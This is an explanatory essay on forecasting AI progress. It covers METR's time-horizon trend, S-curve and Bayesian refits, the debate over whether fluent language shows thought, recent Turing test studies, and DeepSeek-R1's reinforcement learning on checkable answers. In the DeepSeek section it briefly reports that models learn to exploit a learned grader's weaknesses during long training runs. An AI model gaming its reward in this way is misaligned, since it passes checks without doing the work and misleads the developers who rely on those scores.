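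But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's caveats, that the index measures easily verified tasks and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

### The case for an S-curve

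METR does not fit S-curves to its data because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Without one, tiny differences between data points can produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, answer that the bend has already happened. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a simple S-curve:

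h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ1·d + δ2)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and the two δs set the steepness and timing. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, after which the horizon would gain fewer minutes each month until it levelled off.

The curve fit the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in logarithms, and their curve has three adjustable numbers while METR's has two. They also measured both errors on the data they had used for fitting, so a close fit is weak evidence about the future.

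Measuring errors in minutes gives the few most recent models most of the weight. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at zero would be off by about five minutes on the old suite, the same as a 3% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This weighting hides a problem with the simple S-curve, whose percentage growth rate falls throughout and is half its early value by the inflection point. On that curve, doubling times should have lengthened up to June 2025, but the ones METR measured got shorter.

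Ge and colleagues' second model deals with this by splitting ability into two components:

h = γ1 × B × (1 + γ2 × R)

B is the ability of the base model and R is the contribution of reasoning training. Each follows its own S-curve, and R applies only to models that have had that training. In the fit, B's inflection point falls on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and R's falls on 6 June 2026. On this account, progress from larger models and more text was slowing when reasoning training arrived, and the trend continued because of that training.

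They also proved a theorem about what happens when several S-curves multiply. Let

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), x is time, k is the number of components and α, the gap between their inflection points, is at least 2. The theorem has three parts:

- Before time 0, f stays within a constant factor of e^(kx), so it grows exponentially.
- Between the inflection points, f keeps growing, roughly as exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), with a rate that declines.
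- After the last inflection point, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so little growth remains.

This happens because the growth rates of multiplied quantities add. Each component grows at a rate of nearly 1 until its inflection point and hardly at all afterwards. With three widely spaced components, f grows about 20-fold per unit of time, then 7-fold, then 2.7-fold, and then almost stops. Someone who saw only part of this path could easily mistake it for a plain exponential.

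However, the theorem does not match METR's data. The percentage growth rate of such a product can only fall, but the time horizon's growth rate rose after 2024. The fitted model allows growth to speed up because it adds 1 to the reasoning term, so reasoning has no effect until developers introduce it. The argument about recent progress therefore depends on the fitted model, not the theorem.

This is close to Kurzweil's chain of S-curves, except that his paradigms replace one another, while the components in Ge and colleagues' model remain and multiply one another. The larger disagreement is that Kurzweil expects the limits of one paradigm to lead to another, while Ge and colleagues do not assume a successor. They leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

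### Checking the S-curves against later models

A simple S-curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. On the suite that Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve's value at its inflection point in early June should therefore be about 100 minutes, and its ceiling about 200.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the same suite. METR published that score in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the newest model the paper lists is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November. This one score is not decisive, because its confidence interval ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours.

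The January 2026 suite gives a second comparison. A simple S-curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection, so if the inflection came in June 2025, o3's score of 121 minutes implies a ceiling of about four hours. Doubling the score of GPT-5, which came out two months later, still gives only about seven hours. Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, or just over seven on the private tasks alone, so this S-curve does not fit the results.

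The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubling every 196 days, METR's line reaches just under six hours in early June 2026. By then, on the model's dates, both components have passed their inflection points. Each can at most double after that, so under the model the horizon can at most quadruple, to about 23 hours. It would probably stop well short of that, because the base component has had longer to level off.

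If GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, it is well beyond that limit. It is also far above METR's original trend line, which would have reached only about eight hours by September. The later data therefore distinguish between the two forecasts, and growth was faster than either. This result is provisional because the Astra figure is second-hand and comes from a new suite, and the previous change of suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%.

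None of this rules out a plateau. Refitting the two-part model with later data can move its last inflection point to 2027. Ge and colleagues presented their analysis as a plausible alternative and accepted that continued exponential growth was also plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but results from 2026 models have so far not supported that claim.

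### Several curves through the same points

A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results, with ability on a logarithmic scale. One is a straight line, which represents exponential growth in the time horizon. Two others, a quadratic and a power law, allow faster-than-exponential growth, and the fourth levels off. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but their predictions diverge soon after the data ends.

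| Shape | Average date for a one-month horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Levelling off | almost never | – |

The straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate. A METR researcher replied that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit results going back to 2019 better. The post's author then added the older models and still found little difference in fit, although none of the smooth curves fitted a kink around 2024 well.

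Under the first three shapes, the predicted dates for reaching a one-month horizon differ by less than a year. For a forecast of a year or two, the exact form of acceleration matters much less than whether the trend levels off, and past data alone cannot rule out a levelling off.

### How long the trend might last

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* partly in reply to Ge and colleagues. He pointed to a chart showing the next model released after their analysis above their curve. He argued that all exponential trends end, but not necessarily when someone is analysing them.

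He then applied Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that estimates how much longer a trend will last from its age, to AI. He dated the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. By this rule, the chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%.

The calculation assumes that the lengths of such trends follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few last far longer than the rest. Alexander himself wondered what that could mean for AI. The calculation also assumes we are observing the trend at a random point in its life, but people may pay most attention to a trend when it is most spectacular, which could be near its end.

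The chance that the trend will end soon depends heavily on when it began. If it began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it is about two years old and has an even chance of ending within the next two years. If it began in 2017, a date Alexander also considered, that chance falls to 18%. It is also unclear what counts as an ending. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight, the recent trend would end, but growth would still be close to its average since 2019.

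People also know something about the process behind this trend, including roughly how fast spending on chips can grow and for how long. Alexander challenges those who expect an early plateau to say which limit will cause it.

Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, objects to both sides. He complains that supporters of METR's exponential don't say which observations would make them abandon it instead of adjusting the doubling time. The same applies to Lindy's law, since a 22% chance is compatible with either outcome. As an alternative, he describes the physicist Didier Sornette's model of financial bubbles, which predicts a sudden change within a range of dates and is wrong if the change doesn't come in that range. Runchey did not apply it to AI, because it has seven adjustable numbers and METR's record is too short to determine them.

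His demand is reasonable, but a fitted curve can be shown wrong even when nobody has said in advance what would count against it. Ge and colleagues' equation implied a ceiling of about 200 minutes, and later models exceeded it. METR's line could also be shown wrong. If new models stayed below about 80 hours through 2027, after reaching a working week in September 2026, that would be hard to reconcile with a doubling time of either four or seven months.

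### What a time horizon leaves out

Completing a task half the time is too unreliable for much real work. METR also reports the length that a model completes 80% of the time:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. A lead researcher on METR's original paper explained in a later post that the same two fitted numbers determine both horizons, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more, but METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon.

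Even the 80% figures are in dispute. METR's figure for a model that was apparently Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. The Bayesian reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. A statistician who works with METR also considered random tasks and got results about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The dispute affects estimates of what a model can do today much more than estimates of the growth rate, because it shifts the whole series up or down.

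Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and using computers through their screens. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. METR found similar exponential trends in other areas. The gap puts visual computer use about two years behind software if its horizon doubles every four months, as software's has recently done, or three to four years behind if it doubles every seven months.

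METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and require no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's existing code. METR therefore compares a model with a new employee or a freelance contractor rather than someone who knows the project. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks, and follow-up work found that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

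Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the group of human testers as small and biased. METR accepts that the best engineers would be faster than the people it timed. If they were faster by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would shrink but the doubling time would stay the same. The artificial tasks are a more serious problem, because developers train models on similar automatically marked problems, so progress on METR's suite could outpace progress elsewhere. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has happened, and that horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter and growing more slowly.

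The November 2026 update tried to measure AI on less tidy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to what people mean by judgement than repairing a program is. One round of results cannot show how fast models are improving, so nobody can yet say whether this ability follows the exponential trend.

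## Does fluent language show an ability to think?

Most people judge chatbots by how well they write. The third step of the argument is that good writing is evidence that chatbots will soon be able to think. Whether good writing is evidence of this depends on how language and thought are connected in people and in language models.

### Why fluent speech suggests a mind

In people, fluent language is usually a sign of an ability to think. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that everyday sentences draw on what the speaker knows, wants and can work out. For example, someone who tells a 15-year-old that she can't go to a bar has applied a rule about age to her case. Until recently, only people produced long stretches of coherent language, so listeners rarely had to separate the quality of the language from the thought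 behind it.

Fluent language is an unreliable guide to the ability to think, even among people. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026) notes in *Language Is Not All You Need* that confusing fluency with intelligence biases listeners against people who stutter or speak with an accent.

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a very simple chatbot that matched keywords in what a user typed and often turned the user's own words into a question. It had no model of the conversation's subject, yet users attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect.

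In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing made conversation a formal test, which he called the imitation game and which is now known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine that both try to seem human. Turing argued that if judges cannot reliably tell them apart, they have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. The test is harder than writing an essay because the judge can choose any subject and follow up on a weak answer. How hard it is depends on what the judge asks and for how long.

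### A two-hour test and a five-minute test

The rules of Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor require long conversations. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor doubted that a computer could understand subtle human experiences and emotions.

As Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out, a committee on which both sides are represented chooses three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge chats with all four candidates for two hours each, so one trial involves 24 hours of conversation. The computer has to meet two conditions:

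- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. In a single trial, a computer exactly as convincing as the people would meet the second condition more than half the time, because ties count in its favour, but would still sometimes fail by chance. Each session has at least three trials, and the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

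In 2014 news outlets reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test in conversations of about five minutes. Kurzweil called the announcement premature, although it appeared to favour his side of the bet. He had tried the program and found that it repeated itself and lost track of the conversation. According to the Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be?*, he expected a long period of disputed claims before a clear pass.

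Much better evidence supports a more recent claim, made by Jones and Bergen (2025) in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 284 students and online workers, who took turns as judges and as human candidates. A judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The results cover 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

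| System | Share of games in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges took it for the human significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, so they found it more convincing than real people. Interia's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga* reports that the journal PNAS published the study in May 2026. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), adds that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

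The persona used in the experiment was an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't claim to know much about the world. Adopting this persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the model or its ability to reason. The difference came from the model's style and from how much knowledge it showed.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only about 12%. When explaining their choices, they most often cited the candidate's linguistic style. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, which helps explain why a program from the 1960s did as well as GPT-4o.

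Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than the person in the other chat window. This is a good reason to think GPT-4.5 is skilled at imitating people in short conversations. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures human-likeness directly and intelligence only indirectly, if at all.

The two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet would give judges time to set long problems, return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. Forecasters on Metaculus have given a pass an 85% chance in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*. A failure would not prove that the computer reasons badly, since it might fail because it solved a problem faster than any person could or knew too much.

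### Language and thought in the human brain

Mahowald and colleagues call the inference from fluent text to thought the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They also warn against the reverse mistake of concluding that a program which reasons badly has learned little about language. To avoid both, they distinguish two kinds of competence:

- Formal competence is getting the form of language right. It includes knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" is correct even though the singular word "bedroom" comes just before the verb.
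- Functional competence is using language to achieve things in the world. It also requires abilities outside language, such as reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people.

Fluency is close to formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. A model can have this without functional competence, which includes the ability to reason. For example, models have learned the sentence pattern in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but they can struggle to conclude from that sentence that improving the syntax will improve the semantics.

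*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews the brain research behind this distinction. Many of the studies use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. Researchers first find a person's language network by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to a control, such as lists of made-up words. They then measure activity in the same areas while the person does other tasks.

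The language network responds to sentences whether people hear, read or sign them. It does not respond this way to arithmetic, logic problems or computer code. Demanding problems of these kinds activate a different set of areas, the multiple demand network, and thinking about other people's beliefs activates a third.

A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether the person needs them to do it. Studies of aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, help answer that question. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can produce and understand a few words at most, yet some can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about cause and effect. Researchers test these patients' vocabulary and grammar to check that they have lost language itself rather than just the ability to speak.

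These cases show that an adult can reason without working language. The chatbot argument depends instead on whether language can be fluent when reasoning is poor. Fedorenko and colleagues think it can, arguing that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. Mahowald and colleagues cite evidence that patients with more damage to the multiple demand network do worse on tests of novel problem-solving, which fits the view that reasoning depends on more than the language network. Fedorenko is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.

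### How language might build thought

An opposing paper, *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026), argues that language helps to create human intelligence as well as express it. A vocabulary contains thousands of abstractions that earlier generations worked out. Very few people could invent number words, for instance, but children learn them easily along with the rest of their language. People who never learn number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers every day.

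The same reasoning applies to language models. Word counts are enough to guess that "morning" often follows "good", but learning about the things that texts describe helps a model predict the next word well across recipes, scientific papers and conversations. Lupyan and colleagues therefore think that a powerful enough system trained on enough text learns a compressed model of the world as people understand it, including many causal links.

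They accept that grammar has its own brain areas, but deny that this makes other kinds of thought independent of language. Processing may become specialised as people gain expertise. Vision also has its own brain areas, yet hearing a word can help people see an object that they would otherwise miss. Their evidence comes from several kinds of research:

- Deaf children who have not learned a conventional sign language struggle with some tasks that involve spatial reasoning or understanding what others believe.
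- People with aphasia can have trouble with non-verbal reasoning tests and with focusing on a single property, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share.
- Healthy adults find it harder to learn rules and focus on a single property when researchers interfere with their use of language during the task.

Each finding has another possible explanation. Children without a shared language also miss out on conversation and much teaching. Strokes often damage areas next to the language network, which could explain why people with aphasia reason worse on average even though some reason well. A task that interferes with language may also use up attention. Language may still play a role in thinking, but these other explanations make the size of that role hard to estimate.

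Some of the evidence may be reconciled if language helps people develop ways of thinking that they can later use without it. Fedorenko and colleagues find no clear case of an adult needing language for any form of thought, but they call the evidence on childhood development complex and controversial. An adult who reasons well after a stroke has damaged their language may have learned some of those skills through language years earlier. Lupyan and colleagues suggest this is true of understanding other minds, which deaf children without a sign language struggle to develop but people with aphasia largely keep. Development is also the more relevant comparison for a language model, because the dispute is over what a system can learn from text.

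*The Larger Language Mistake*, by a writer using the name rollofthedice2, makes a related objection to Benjamin Riley's article in The Verge, which used Fedorenko's research to argue that language models emulate communication and cannot reason. Language can contain a lot of information about thought even if the brain handles the two in different places. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves write that language "reflects" the sophistication of human cognition. Brain scans cannot establish how much of that sophistication a machine can recover from text.

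Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper with Mahowald and colleagues, takes a position between the two sides. He calls language "the human superpower" and thinks it vastly extends thought, but he holds that it does so by extending an existing ability to model the world, predict the effects of actions and choose among them. Mice and babies do this without language, and babies use it to learn to talk. Language models start with text instead, and he expects abilities acquired in that order to be uneven. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders.

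An experiment with toy blocks illustrates his alternative. Researchers described a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks and asked people which colour would fall more if someone bumped the table. Tenenbaum's team had a language model translate each description into a small program that simulated the blocks. The average of a few simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as in an earlier version of the study that used pictures. By contrast, a January 2025 study found that language models trained on images did poorly at matching people's judgements about whether a tower of blocks was stable.

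The experiment shows that a language model can work well with a separate model of the physical world, but it leaves open whether a language model could learn one from text. Tenenbaum acknowledges that researchers wrote at least part of the simulation code themselves, and he regards training ever-larger models as a bet worth pursuing. Lupyan and colleagues agree that the kinds of intelligence found in other animals don't require language. The disagreement is mainly about abstract reasoning, and they propose testing this directly by comparing systems trained on language with systems trained only on other data. They predict that systems trained without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

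### Looking for the same division inside models

A language model is not necessarily organised like a brain. It learns grammar and reasoning from the same text, and its developers do not build in separate parts for them.

Language models have some similarities with the brain's language network, and researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict how that network will respond to new sentences. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed a model through training and found that its activity came to predict responses in the left side of the brain, where most people's language network lies, better than those in the right. This happened between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, just as the model began to write well-formed prose. Its scores in mathematics, knowledge and common sense did not follow the same pattern. The similarity therefore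 appears to reflect fluency and is not evidence that the model thinks as people do.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the division directly by studying five models on ten tasks. Five of the tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. The other five were functional, such as tracking which object was in which box, choosing a year later than a given one and naming a country's capital.

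For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to perform the task. Take the phrase "the keys on the cabinet", which should lead to "are". The researchers ran the model on this phrase but replaced all activity outside the proposed circuit with activity from "the key on the cabinet", which should lead to "is". If the model still favoured "are", the circuit was doing the work. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

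F = (m_C − m_0)/(m − m_0)

Here m is the whole model's performance, m_0 is its performance when all its activity comes from the altered phrase, and m_C is its performance when only the circuit works normally. A score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's performance. The researchers used the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85. For verb agreement, that circuit contained 0.71% of the model's connections on average.

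They then compared the circuits on two measures. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task performs another.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

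If the models had a single language network like the one in the brain, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap much more with one another than with those for functional tasks, but the difference was small. Cross-task faithfulness better supported a division, because circuits did better on tasks of their own kind, although still poorly. When the researchers repeated the analysis with individual neurons and larger components, the formal tasks again grouped together on this measure.

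Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure because it accounts for how much each connection matters. They take no position on the brain itself. Critics say the case for a separate language network in the brain relies too heavily on fMRI.

Later studies also have mixed results. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that circuits for arithmetic are largely separate from those for language, even when the sentences are about as structurally complex as the sums. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes damaging models to imitate types of aphasia. The damage disrupted specific language functions, even though the circuits involved overlapped considerably.

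These results support the warning that good grammar doesn't guarantee good reasoning, since the two can depend on partly different mechanisms. But they are little evidence about difficult reasoning. Hanna and colleagues used models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining, and naming the capital of France is much easier than writing a long proof. Finding separate circuits also doesn't contradict Lupyan and colleagues, because a model may have acquired both circuits by learning to predict the same text.

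### Fluency came before strong reasoning

Fluency shows that a model has learned a great deal from text. Mahowald and colleagues cite an English construction that occurs only 58 times in 7 billion sentences, yet models can to some extent distinguish correct uses of it from incorrect ones. Models can also make verbs agree with their subjects in nonsense sentences, which they are unlikely to have memorised. These results count against the view that chatbots merely repeat their training text.

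Once a model is fluent, however, its fluency is little guide to further progress. Mahowald and colleagues compared how successive models completed "The meaning of life is". GPT-2, from 2019, wrote grammatical sentences that made limited sense, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 both wrote coherent answers that a person might have given. On BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, a 2023 model trained on roughly as much text as a child might hear scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. With scores already this close to the human level, the test can hardly separate GPT-4 from later models, although METR's time horizon rose from a few minutes to many hours between them.

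*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of small models. As the models got larger, their BLiMP scores rose early and levelled off, reaching 82% in the largest. Their average on tests of physical common sense, keeping track of situations and spotting absurdities lagged behind, reaching 76%. The study calls this gap modest, and percentages from different tests are hard to compare. Models that predicted text better also tended to do better on these functional tests, though six models are too few to be sure. Learning to predict text may therefore help with both grammar and these other skills, but grammar improves sooner.

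Strong performance on multi-step problems came later, after developers added reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Fluency may still have been a useful sign, because this training builds on what a model learned in pretraining. Lupyan and colleagues similarly argue that the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant works only if the pretrained model is large enough. But fluency doesn't show when developers will find the right training method. GPT-3 was writing coherent prose in 2020, and OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until late 2024.

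## Tests of reasoning

OpenAI kept the training of its first reasoning model largely private. DeepSeek published its method, which *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in enough detail to follow.

### Training on checkable answers

DeepSeek began with V3 Base, a model fresh from pretraining, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Each problem went through four steps:

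1. The model writes 16 attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program checks the final answers. In mathematics it compares them with the known answer, and in coding it runs the attempts on test cases. Leaving aside an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The program compares each score with the average for the group.
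4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps the model from changing too much at once.

The comparison in step 3 gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation)

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 scores. If four attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

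| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push. A problem that the model always fails, or always solves, teaches it nothing.

Nobody showed the model how to reason. Over 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, it wrote about 5.3 million attempts. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

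This model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote badly, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek then tried starting the training with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The resulting model followed instructions much better, scoring 72% on one test compared with R1-Zero's 47%, but its AIME score fell to 59%. Later stages of training reversed that drop. A model's prose can therefore become more readable during training while its reasoning gets worse, which is another reason not to infer one from the other.

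The method depends on a reliable check. DeepSeek did not train a second model to grade the reasoning because it found that, in long training runs, the first model learns to exploit such a grader's weaknesses. DeepSeek did use learned graders for general requests, where no program can check the answer, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people wherever a reliable check exists, and to progress more slowly where one is hard to build, as in writing.

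### New ability or better odds

R1-Zero may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent at problems that V3 Base already solved now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared these explanations on other models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

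1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a trained model always solves 60 out of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model solves about 2. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 60, but the base model solves about 99.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. Trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models were also quite likely to produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that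 the training makes good solutions more frequent without adding new kinds, and that it causes models to lose some rare ones.

With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. However, a small language model judged the reasoning, and people checked only some of its verdicts. Yue and colleagues had also checked by hand for lucky guesses, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that one base model solved. Base models also overtook trained ones in coding, where luck is an even weaker explanation because it is nearly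 impossible to pass a full set of test cases by guessing.

Wen and colleagues also proved that rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning behind it. Suppose 30% of attempts reason soundly, and sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average score is then 0.41. Sound attempts have an average advantage of +1.0 and faulty ones −0.43, so training favours sound reasoning even though the program checks only the answer. The effect depends on the gap between 90% and 20%, so it would be much weaker on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

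Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a small model from scratch so that they knew everything in its training data. They pretrained it on artificial word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty and graded every step of the solutions.

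- On problems within the pretraining range, the model succeeded more often on the first attempt but gained nothing at 128 attempts, which matches Yue and colleagues' result.
- Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised its success at 128 attempts, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations.
- Training only on problems far beyond its range brought little benefit.

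The last result follows from the advantage formula, since a group of 16 failures gives no signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of this gain comes from the teacher's solutions, since Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve.

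*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new ability as solving at least one problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. That standard is too strict to be useful because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. It also doesn't count gains in reliability. A model that is usually right the first time is much more useful to someone who asks a question once and can't tell which of a thousand answers is right.

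The dispute affects forecasts of how long the gains can last. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities acquired in pretraining, the gains will stop once a model reliably finds every solution its base model could find. The controlled study suggests that training could pass that limit, because each gain brings harder problems within reach. But that study used a model with 100 million parameters, and the other experiments used models with at most 32 billion, so tests of the largest models are better evidence of how much reinforcement learning can improve reasoning.

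### Familiar problems with altered details

Altered-problem tests guard against contamination by changing the surface details of a well-known problem but keeping its logic. A model that reasons should do equally well on both versions. In 2024 researchers at Apple altered GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, in this way and called the result GSM-Symbolic. Changing the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered most models' scores, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered some by as much as 65%. For example, when a problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, models subtracted five from the total. OpenAI's first reasoning model made this kind of mistake less often than most.

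Details in school problems usually matter, so some of these mistakes may come from a reasonable guess about how to read the question. They still show a weakness, because a good reasoner would see that small kiwis count as kiwis.

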